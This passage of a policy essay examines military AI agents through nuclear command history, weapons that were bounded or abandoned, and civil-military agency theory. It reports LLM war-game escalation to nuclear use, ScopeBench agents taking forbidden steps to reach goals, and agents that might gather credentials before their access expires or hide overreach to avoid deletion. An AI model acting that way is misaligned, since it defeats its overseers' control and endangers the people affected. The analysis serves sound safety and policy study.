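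The researchers then compared games with and without the president's three priorities. Adding them made the models less restrained, although one of the three was to avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 more often fired at Chinese vessels and used the AI weapon in fully automatic mode. GPT-4 and GPT-4o less often chose to hold fire unless fired upon.

The models may have been following the president's ranking, even though their behavior looks like disobedience. He put the lives of service members first and escalation last, and shooting early can seem to protect a ship's crew. An experienced adviser would probably know that a war with China would kill far more Americans than a collision with small boats, but that isn't in the order. The models also ignored instructions that should have mattered a great deal, since describing every player as a pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant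 difference. Those results also come from old models, and Lamparth and colleagues set the crisis in a single place with a fixed script.

### What a deadline changed

Payne's games were longer, and the models could learn from each other's behaviour. Two fictional nuclear powers moved at the same time each turn. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the 30 options from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the options.

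In 95% of the games, at least one side reached limited nuclear use (450 points) or higher. This somewhat overstates actual use, since two of the higher options only threaten a strike on cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose lesser actions, which the game's random accidents then escalated to all-out war. In one of these two, GPT-5.2 had ordered several small nuclear strikes and described them as strictly limited to military targets.

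No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which is roughly what the United States first set out to achieve in Korea. That action made up only 6.9% of choices.

GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when it had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight. Payne suggests that the model's safety training set a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition, though he notes that an outsider cannot prove this. A buyer who tested the model only in crises without deadlines would have greatly overestimated its caution.

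The deadline may not fully explain this, because the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. One prompt included the line "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation", and in another scenario defeat would end the independence of the model's country. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Either way, the models fought harder when the prompt made losing sound worse, much as Clausewitz would expect of people. Staff officers who exaggerated a threat when briefing an agent could therefore make it less restrained without changing its formal limits.

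The rules made restrained players likely to lose, so GPT-5.2's defeats in the games without deadlines don't confirm that restrained states lose to unrestrained ones. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but dead civilians, lost allies and angry voters did not affect the score, and a side got no credit for restoring the old border and stopping there.

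The sample is also small. With 21 games spread over three models and seven scenarios, each combination has only a few games, and one or two different endings would noticeably change the win rates. Payne adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He expects governments to use them for tasks such as selecting targets and predicting how an enemy will respond, where a model's tendency to escalate would influence the advice leaders receive.

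## Nuclear command and the always/never dilemma

Governments want their nuclear weapons to be ready within minutes and always work when the country's leaders order their use, or the weapons won't deter a surprise attack. They also want the weapons never to work without an order, because an accident or a rogue officer could start the war these weapons are meant to prevent. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992).

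Most measures that help with one demand hurt the other. A coded lock stops a thief, but it also stops an authorized crew that hasn't received the code. Giving the code to more people solves that problem but gives more people the power to start a war. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Scott Sagan, who studied accidents in the US nuclear forces, writes that politicians had asked the military commands "to do the impossible".

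### Three steps to a launch

Suppose a crew has to complete three independent steps before a missile will fire, and each step works 99% of the time when leaders have ordered a launch. The missile then works with probability

$$0.99^3 \approx 0.97.$$

Suppose too that each step wrongly lets through one unauthorized attempt in 1,000. All three do so together with probability

$$0.001^3 = 10^{-9},$$

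or once in a billion attempts. If the government drops two of the steps, the missile works 99% of the time, but one unauthorized attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The government has gained two percentage points of readiness and made a wrongful launch a million times more likely.

The figures that make this look like a very bad trade leave out time. If the three steps take 12 minutes and enemy missiles arrive in 10, the chance of launching before they hit falls from 97% to zero. A government that fears such an attack may drop steps even if each one is very reliable.

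It could instead build a second command post with its own three steps, which in theory would nearly remove the dilemma. The chance that at least one post could launch would be about 99.9%, and the chance of a wrongful launch would rise only to about two in a billion.

One of these figures is easier to check than the other, however. According to Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), the US military tests its nuclear command system and estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out. No series of exercises could confirm a failure rate of one in a billion.

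### When safeguards fail together

Sagan objects in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that failures are rarely independent. Three steps may share a computer, a power supply or a mistaken belief about what the enemy is doing. If a shared fault defeats all three steps in one of every 100,000 unauthorized attempts, the chance of a wrongful launch per attempt is about 10,000 times the original estimate, and adding a fourth step with the same weakness would not reduce it.

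Backups can also cause accidents. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the bomber's crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked or a cable had broken. In January 1968 a B-52 on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan points out that a nuclear explosion there could have cut off contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, as headquarters expected a Soviet attack to do.

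He also doubts that military organizations learn much from such events. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), he argues that officials tend to blame a faulty part or a careless individual and persuade themselves that the system as a whole is foolproof.

### Locks that the services resisted

By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. Members of Congress who inspected them that year found American bombs on allied aircraft, some guarded by a single American sentry. They worried mainly that an ally might seize or use the weapons.

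Engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, had begun work on a coded lock that would keep a weapon from arming until someone entered the right number. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough and that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Sandia first called the lock a "prescribed action link". The name later became *permissive action link*, or PAL, which officials hoped would sound less restrictive to the military. President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis.

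The Navy did not put PALs on its submarine missiles during the Cold War because a submerged crew might never receive the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denied this. If Blair was right, the locks met the civilians' requirement on paper without restraining anyone.

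### Authority handed out in advance

American presidents also loosened control in these years. In the mid-1950s, according to the National Security Archive, President Eisenhower let commanders use nuclear weapons to defend US territory against air attack. He approved broader instructions in late 1959, as documents in the Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) show. Under this practice, called predelegation, top commanders could order a nuclear response themselves if the Soviet Union launched missiles at the United States and nobody could reach the president.

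Eisenhower attached conditions to the advance authority he gave commanders to use nuclear weapons. The instructions to Strategic Air Command refer to a nuclear attack that has "in fact occurred", confirmed by procedures the president had approved, at a time when commanders cannot reach the Joint Chiefs. The Office of the Historian has published these instructions with large deletions, and the paragraph on operational limits is still secret. The Los Angeles Times reports that Kennedy and Johnson apparently continued the arrangement.

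Some of the conditions were easier to meet than they sound. Commanders in the Pacific routinely lost contact with their superiors, though this was supposed to be a sign of catastrophe. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command there around 1960, found that Admiral Harry Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day. Felt had passed the authority on to officers below him, and their ships and bases regularly lost contact with Hawaii.

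Other nuclear-armed states face a similar problem. Wellerstein (2020) finds that in practically all of them, a single leader holds the authority to use nuclear weapons. An enemy might therefore hope to prevent retaliation by killing that leader. Each British prime minister writes a sealed letter telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A 2022 North Korean law goes further and calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. Outsiders don't know whether North Korea has machinery for this or relies on standing orders to officers. Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that delegating nuclear authority to lower commanders early in a crisis makes escalation more likely.

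### How Soviet planners bought time

The Soviet Union took a different approach, which Podvig (2025) pieces together in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* from memoirs, interviews and a few documents. Around 1970, Soviet leaders decided to plan on absorbing an American attack and then retaliating. In peacetime, their missiles physically could not carry out a launch order. If radars or satellites reported an attack, the General Staff would call the political leaders, who could issue a "preliminary command" that connected the channels for a launch order without launching any missiles. The General Staff would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before the leaders decided whether to fire.

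The preliminary command let Soviet leaders respond to a warning without having to trust it. They could wait, and keep humans in control for longer, because their aim in retaliating was limited. In one document, Soviet planners assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States, which they considered enough. If they had wanted to destroy as many American targets as possible, every launcher lost on the ground would have reduced the number they could hit, and they would have had a strong reason to fire at the first alarm.

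The plan depended on someone surviving to give the order. In the 1980s the Soviet Union therefore deployed Perimeter, a system of rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to the missile silos. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, once someone had switched it on, Perimeter was supposed to check for nuclear explosions and for contact with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and found no contact, it would transfer launch authority to the crew on duty in a deep bunker.

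Soviet officials discussed a version of Perimeter that would launch without the crew. According to Podvig, the idea lacked support among the leadership and the system never operated that way. Outsiders do not know how much freedom the bunker crew had. Two Soviet veterans told Wired, as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that the system was meant to calm the "hotheads" in Moscow. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain would have less reason to launch early on a doubtful warning. The account is flattering and comes from people close to the programme, but it fits the rest of the Soviet procedure.

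In the late 1970s, the United States moved towards faster launch by adding to its war plans an option to fire while enemy missiles were still in flight. Blair thought this weakened the safeguard of confirming an attack before responding. Russia may be moving in the same direction. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, though Podvig notes that the wording may be meant mainly to keep attackers uncertain.

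### What people did during the false alarms

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got onto the live displays of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. In his memoirs, former CIA director Robert Gates writes that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call said that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places these calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to June 1980.

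A faulty computer chip costing about 46 cents caused the June 1980 alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally 000, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. At 2:25 on the morning of 3 June, SAC's screens showed two missiles, then 200. Two minutes later, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The Pentagon's command centre later saw 200 missiles as well, but this did not independently confirm SAC's warning, because the same chip had produced both.

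The officers also had direct data from satellites and radars, which showed no attack, but the alert still lasted 33 minutes. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the sequence. NORAD gave the all-clear at 2:28, and by about 2:40 every command post was convinced that the data indicating an attack were false. Yet at 2:49 the duty officer at the Pentagon raised the conference call to a more serious level, and two minutes later an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Three days later, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

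Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of irretrievable action. Sagan was less sure, since the same alarm might have ended differently during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project concludes that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little, because the operators kept following their checklists despite the good evidence in front of them. If an AI system had generated the warning display, a call to NORAD might not have helped unless someone there knew how the system had reached its assessment.

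In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a war with five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars had detected nothing. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) praises his decision, which many accounts credit with saving the world, but notes that at least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm and that Soviet procedure did not allow a launch until nuclear explosions had occurred.

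People were most useful in these incidents when they had a second source of information, some idea of how a real war would start, and enough time to think. Replacing them with even a good computer would have been very dangerous. In 1979 and 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held more than 3,000 conferences about possible missile launches. At that rate, a computer that could launch on its own and misjudged one event in 10,000 would start a nuclear war once every six or seven years.

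### How far the precedent reaches

The Cold War is good evidence that rivals will accept military disadvantages to restrain their most powerful weapons. Kennedy accepted locks that might fail in wartime, and Soviet leaders accepted the loss of most of their land-based launchers in exchange for time to be sure an attack was real. Neither side needed a treaty to make these choices. The Soviet Union never tried to explain its launch procedures to the Americans, because it wanted control of its weapons for its own sake.

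Leaders loosened nuclear restraints when they feared that an attack would disarm or kill them before they could respond. Predelegation, Perimeter and North Korea's law all originated in this fear. A state that can survive a first strike can keep more checks on the use of its weapons. This is a reason to maintain backup networks and manual procedures that would keep working after a rival's attack, so that commanders aren't pushed into giving AI agents wider authority beforehand.

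The nuclear precedent is weaker for AI agents because they act constantly, whereas states have used nuclear weapons in only one war, so leaders can reserve every decision for themselves. Suppose an armed force runs 1,000 agents, and each has 1,000 opportunities a day to exceed its orders. A single check that fails once in 1,000 times could let through 1,000 overreaches a day. Three such checks, if independent, would all fail together once in a billion times, which could let through about one overreach every three years.

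A bomb also has no goals and doesn't look for a way around its lock, whereas the agents in ScopeBench often took a forbidden step when it led to their goal. Using other AI systems as checks might not help much if they were copies of the same model, since they would probably share its blind spots. Sagan's objection would then apply to the software as it did to the chip.

Inspectors can check a treaty by counting missiles and bombers, but counting AI agents wouldn't help because their owner can copy them in seconds. A government can still put locks on its own agents, as Kennedy did with American bombs.

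### Promises about AI and nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. China joined the United States in a narrower statement on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) quotes the White House as saying that the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". China's official summary made the same point. The statement has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision itself, so either side could still use AI to produce the warning on which a leader bases that decision.

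Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 similarly states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle of a human in the loop, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control*.

Nuclear-armed states have been much less willing to let others set the rule. A UN General Assembly resolution of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The earlier committee vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that no nuclear weapons state supported the resolution. Three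 of the opponents had made the 2022 pledge, so their votes more likely reflect dislike of outside regulation than a plan to automate launches. The Arms Control Association reports that the American delegation also objected to a companion resolution on military AI, which it saw as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology".

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed safeguards that go beyond the launch decision, as described in the Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants a ban on autonomous attacks against those systems and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the US and Chinese governments can't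 use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still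 have to decide which actions count as major.

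## Weapons given up or restricted because they could not be controlled

Nuclear-armed states kept weapons that frightened them and put locks on them. If armed forces usually go further and reject weapons they cannot control, few will buy open-ended AI agents, however much they fear their rivals. Since 1907, governments have abandoned some weapons they distrusted and bounded others, which means they kept them but limited where, when or for how long they worked. They have also kept some badly controlled weapons without effective limits.

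### Gas that blew back

The British army first used poison gas on 25 September 1915, at Loos in northern France. Sir Douglas Haig planned to release 5,100 cylinders of chlorine, about 140 tons, from his own front line, according to *The Battle of Loos, 1915*. Only the wind could carry it to the Germans. According to Forces War Records, the officer in charge of the gas at the northern end of the line declined to release it until his superiors ordered him to, and the wind then pushed it back over British troops. The army counted 2,632 gas casualties among its own men. Very few of them died, according to the National Army Museum, and total British casualties at Loos exceeded 50,000.

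The British army released gas again less than three weeks later, because Germany had been using it since April and British commanders wanted to be able to retaliate. Later in the war, both sides fired most of their gas in shells, which were much safer for the user because they burst well beyond the user's own trenches. The fault at Loos therefore led to a better delivery method and more use of gas.

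### Mines, torpedoes and the one-hour rule

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, sea mines broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes, where they kept sinking neutral ships after the war ended. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, Chinese delegates said these mines had killed 500 to 600 of their countrymen. Britain, which had the most merchant ships to lose, pressed for strict limits, and Germany resisted many of them.

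The conference settled on Hague Convention VIII. Its first article, in the text published by the Office of the Historian, forbids three things:

- drifting contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them;
- anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose from their moorings;
- torpedoes that stay live after missing their target.

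Navies kept all three weapons, but each rule requires the weapon to disarm itself when control over it ends or soon afterwards.

The convention was legally weak. It bound the parties to a war only if all of them had joined, and Russia does not appear among the signatories listed in the American copy of the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, though it influenced the customary law on sea mines. The convention also does not cover modern mines that react to a ship's magnetism or sound. States still value sea mines highly. In August 2026 American forces struck Iranian launchers loaded with mines that rockets can scatter from a distance. *Iranian Launchers Struck By U.S. Held Exotic And Highly Concerning Rocket-Delivered Sea Mines* (Altman,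 Trevithick and Rogoway, 2026) describes these mines as a great risk to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

### Submarines and the rules they broke

An older rule required a warship to stop a merchant ship, inspect it and get the crew to safety before sinking it. Even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink a submarine that surfaced to do this. If the submarine stayed submerged, its captain had to identify ships through a periscope and could easily mistake a neutral for an enemy.

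Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning in February 1915, then held back after American protests. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared that a new campaign would bring the United States into the war. But the navy's chief of staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months, before American troops could affect the war. Germany resumed the campaign on 1 February 1917. Its submarines passed Holtzendorff's target in April, but the United States declared war that same month, and Britain reduced its shipping losses by sailing merchant ships in escorted convoys.

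Germany, Britain and the United States all reaffirmed the old rule restricting submarine attacks on merchant ships in the 1930s, and all three broke it in the Second World War. The control problem had not changed, but each government decided that sinking ships mattered more than knowing exactly which ships they were.

### Germ weapons after 1969

The strongest evidence that states reject what they cannot control is President Nixon's announcement of 25 November 1969. He gave up biological weapons altogether, saying that biological warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". In the same remarks, he promised only that the United States would never use chemical weapons first, so it could keep a stockpile for retaliation. He was stricter about the weapon that was harder to control. Gas drifts a few kilometres and disperses, while a contagious disease can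 travel back to the country that released it.

Nixon also had other reasons to give up biological weapons. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. Nixon was being criticized over the Vietnam War, and Power (2003), in *Hypocrisy about biological weapons*, writes that he privately saw little military use for germs. He could also retaliate with nuclear weapons. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". Most of the agents in the American arsenal, such as anthrax and tularemia, do not spread easily between people, so the danger of a global epidemic was smaller than Nixon had suggested.

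The armed forces were divided. A memorandum listed in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* shows that Defence Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for the review that led to the decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, however, wanted to keep some capability.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme in secret, largely behind a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the work continued.

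Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, said the programme had prepared smallpox and plague for use as weapons. Both are contagious, so they were harder to control than most of the weapons Nixon had given up. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. The programme continued after a leak killed Soviet citizens, partly because the government could hide the cause.

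### Two missiles that lost their purpose

Project Pluto was an American plan for a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor. It would have flown low and faster than sound, dropping hydrogen bombs along its route. The reactor worked in a 1964 test, running at full power for five minutes, according to NNSS (2023), which manages the former nuclear test site in Nevada. But some in the military objected because the missile would have spread radiation beneath it, perhaps over American allies on the way to its targets. White Eagle Aerospace's *The Missile from Hell* lists other worries, such as what would happen if the guidance failed or nobody could turn off the reactor.

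The Pentagon cancelled Pluto in July 1964. According to Chapman University's *Project Pluto*, it did so because intercontinental ballistic missiles had proved reliable, arrived sooner and faced no effective defence, and because officials considered Pluto too provocative. The heritage page *SLAM* adds that they feared the Soviet Union would feel compelled to build one too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964) reported just before the cancellation that the project was also caught in a fight between Congress and the executive. Ballistic missiles could have led the Pentagon to cancel Pluto even if its exhaust had been clean.

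Russia has since built a similar missile, which Scientific American compares to Pluto. Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 as a way past American missile defences. An explosion that American officials linked to the missile killed at least five Russian specialists in 2019, and Russia says the missile flew 14,000 kilometres in a test in October 2025. Its faults resemble Pluto's, but unlike Washington in 1964, Russia's leaders doubt that their ballistic missiles will always get through, so they have a reason to accept those faults.

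The second missile was an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, which the US Navy fielded in the 1980s. It could fly about 460 kilometres and then search for a ship. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that the Navy withdrew it in the early 1990s partly because officers doubted what it would hit. The geometry explains their doubt. At about 880 kilometres an hour, the missile needed 31 minutes to cover its full range. If a ship sails at speed $v$ for a time $t$ after someone last saw it, it could be anywhere in an area of

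$$\pi (vt)^2.$$

A ship moving at 30 knots covers 29 kilometres in 31 minutes, so the missile might have to search about 2,650 square kilometres and could find a tanker before its target.

The Soviet fleet had also just ceased to be a likely opponent. According to Naval Gazing (2019), the end of the Cold War ended work on a longer-range version of the Harpoon, another anti-ship missile, that would have flown a search pattern if it missed its target at first. The control problem therefore explains at most part of the Tomahawk's withdrawal. The Navy has since returned to the idea. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes a new anti-ship Tomahawk as part of a modernization that also upgrades the missile's communications. If a missile learned its target's position five minutes before arrival, the search area in the example would shrink to about 67 square kilometres.

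### Landmines with a timer, and without one

A landmine can kill a farmer as easily as a soldier, and it may stay live for decades. Governments have tried both giving up landmines and restricting them. In 1996, states amended a protocol on mines to require that anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery disarm themselves. At least 90% must self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

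The second figure is much lower because of a backup called self-deactivation. The mine cannot fire without a component that eventually runs out, typically a battery, so it becomes safe even if its self-destruct mechanism fails.

Campaigners thought these limits were too modest and the talks behind them were hopeless because every state had to agree. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how they turned instead to a complete ban, which representatives of 122 countries signed in Ottawa in December 1997. Ninety-four countries have since finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

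The United States has kept landmines but limits how long they can stay active. In December 2025 the Pentagon (Department of War, 2025) dropped geographic limits on landmines and let regional commanders approve their use. It kept the rule that every mine, including those laid by hand, must self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup in case that fails. In 2020 the Pentagon put the chance of a mine staying active beyond its set time at six in a million, Army Recognition reported. The Stimson Center objects that the stock is nearly 30 years old and that its failure rates are unpredictable.

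A timer also does not protect someone who finds a mine before the timer runs out. In March 2026, photographs from near the Iranian city of Shiraz appeared to show American Gator anti-tank mines, and one man reportedly died when he picked one up beside his car, according to Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'*. UNN's *US allegedly used landmines in Iranian residential area* reports that the American command declined to comment.

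Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine ban in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), the four ministers said that Russia had made their region much more dangerous and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". They promised to keep protecting civilians under the law of war. None of the five countries argued that mines had become easier to control. Finland, which has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, plans to buy a million mines for about €100 million, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. Its officers intend to record where they lay the mines and remove them after a conflict. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return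 to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland wants almost 15 million.

Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty for the duration of the war, because Russia's heavy use of mines gave the aggressor an advantage. The treaty doesn't allow suspension, as the other members affirmed at a meeting described in Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also objected to the withdrawals. In remarks quoted by the Russian outlet RBC, he said that such treaties exist to govern conduct in war, so keeping them in peacetime and dropping them under threat undermines them. But 162 countries remain bound, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), and Lebanon joined during a conflict.

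### What separates the abandoned from the bounded

| Weapon | Fault in control | Who objected | Decision | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas at Loos, 1915 | The wind blew it back | An officer at the cylinders | Kept, later fired in shells | Germany was using it |
| Drifting mines and stray torpedoes, 1907 | Stayed live with nobody in control | China, Britain | Bounded | Losses to neutral trade |
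| Submarines against merchant ships | Could not identify ships safely | The United States, the German chancellor | Bounded on paper, unrestricted in war | Hope of a quick victory |
| US germ weapons, 1969 | Unpredictable spread | Members of Congress, scientists | Abandoned | Little military use, nuclear weapons, protests |
| Soviet germ weapons after 1972 | The same, and a fatal leak | Foreign governments | Kept in secret | No inspections, suspicion of the Americans |
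| Project Pluto, 1964 | Radiation over allies, a reactor that might not stop | Parts of the military | Abandoned | Ballistic missiles, fear of provocation, a budget fight |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk, early 1990s | Might hit the wrong ship | Naval officers | Withdrawn, later revived | End of the Soviet threat |
| US landmines | Stay live, cannot recognize civilians | Campaigners, the Red Cross | Bounded by timers | Value in defence, especially in Korea |
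| Landmines in five European states | The same | Campaigners, the Red Cross | Abandoned, then readopted | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |

The United States gave up germ weapons, Pluto and the anti-ship Tomahawk when it had another way to do the job or no longer needed it done. The five European states gave up their mines when Russia looked less threatening. None of these cases shows an armed force giving up a weapon it badly needed simply because it couldn't control the weapon.

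Control still mattered somewhat in its own right. Nuclear weapons could have replaced chemical and biological weapons equally well as a deterrent, yet Nixon renounced only biological weapons outright. The table may also understate how often militaries reject uncontrollable weapons, because officers probably turn down many designs before anyone builds them, and those decisions leave few records.

Limits lasted where they removed much of the danger without making the weapon much less useful. A torpedo that has missed is no longer useful to the navy that fired it, and a minefield loses most of its value when the battle moves on, so the user gives up almost nothing by disarming them. The rule for submarines would have removed most of their value against merchant ships, and it collapsed in both world wars.

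### Which group an open-ended agent belongs to

At Loos, anyone near the gas cylinders could feel the wind, and the failure was obvious within minutes. But an open-ended agent may be useful until it fails. That makes it more like a landmine, which helps its owner at once and harms others later, or the Soviet germ programme, which seemed to be going well until a leak.

Suppose an agent gains its owner 1 point a month, but has a 1% chance each month of a failure that loses 200 points. On average, the owner loses 1 point a month. Even so, the owner has an 89% chance of a first year without a failure, during which officers will build plans and careers around the agent. If ten states each run such an agent independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one fails within the year. The other states could learn from that failure, but only if they hear of it, and the Soviet government concealed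 the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths for years. Hearing of a failure may not be enough either, since the Russian unit behind NotPetya carried on even though its failure was public.

An open-ended objective is in one respect easier to give up than any weapon in the table, because a government can keep the same software and change its instructions. A government that switches to bounded missions loses only whatever additional gains an open-ended objective would have brought. If officials believe those gains will decide a war, the European withdrawals suggest that they will soon break an earlier promise to use only bounded missions.

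They may then look for a compromise that keeps the unlimited aim but adds a timer. Under a software version of the Hague delegates' one-hour rule, an agent's access would expire an hour after a person last confirmed it. But an agent with more to gain has a reason to find other credentials before its own expire. The rule would also require regular contact, which would be hard to reconcile with the Army's request that its ECHOTRIBBLE agents report back as little as possible.

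## Rulers' fear of losing control of their own forces

The British army's gas hurt its own side by accident at Loos, but an army can also turn on its government deliberately, because the strength it needs to defend the state also enables it to defy the government. *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver, 1996) treats this as the basic problem of civil-military relations. Rulers who fear their officers may welcome machines that always obey, but they could also come to fear an agent that seeks unlimited advantage.

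### Working and shirking

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver treats this as a principal-agent problem. Civilians assign a task, and soldiers choose whether to "work" or "shirk". *Agency Theory*, an assessment of the book, explains that officers are shirking if they energetically pursue a goal that civilians didn't choose, or if they exaggerate the cost of an operation they dislike. Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* adds foot-dragging and leaks to the press. By this definition, an AI agent that gains more than its orders allow is shirking, even if it works hard.

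A simplified version of Feaver's reasoning fits in one line. Let $b$ be what an officer gains by shirking, $d$ the chance that civilians notice, $q$ the chance that they then punish him, and $s$ the severity of the punishment. He shirks if

$$b > dqs.$$

Most principal-agent theories assume that punishment is automatic ($q = 1$). Feaver drops this assumption because civilians may not dare to punish a popular general, and attempts to punish soldiers have set off coups. He thinks American officers mostly obeyed during the Cold War because civilians could monitor them easily and officers expected to be punished if they disobeyed, especially after Truman dismissed MacArthur.

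With software, $q$ can be close to 1, since a minister can delete an agent without having to face its comrades. But the threat of deletion deters an agent only while it has more to gain by continuing to run, and an agent with an open-ended objective always does. The threat gives such an agent as much reason to hide its overreach as to obey, and hiding it lowers $d$. Civilians would do better to reduce $b$ by giving agents aims that overreach does not advance.

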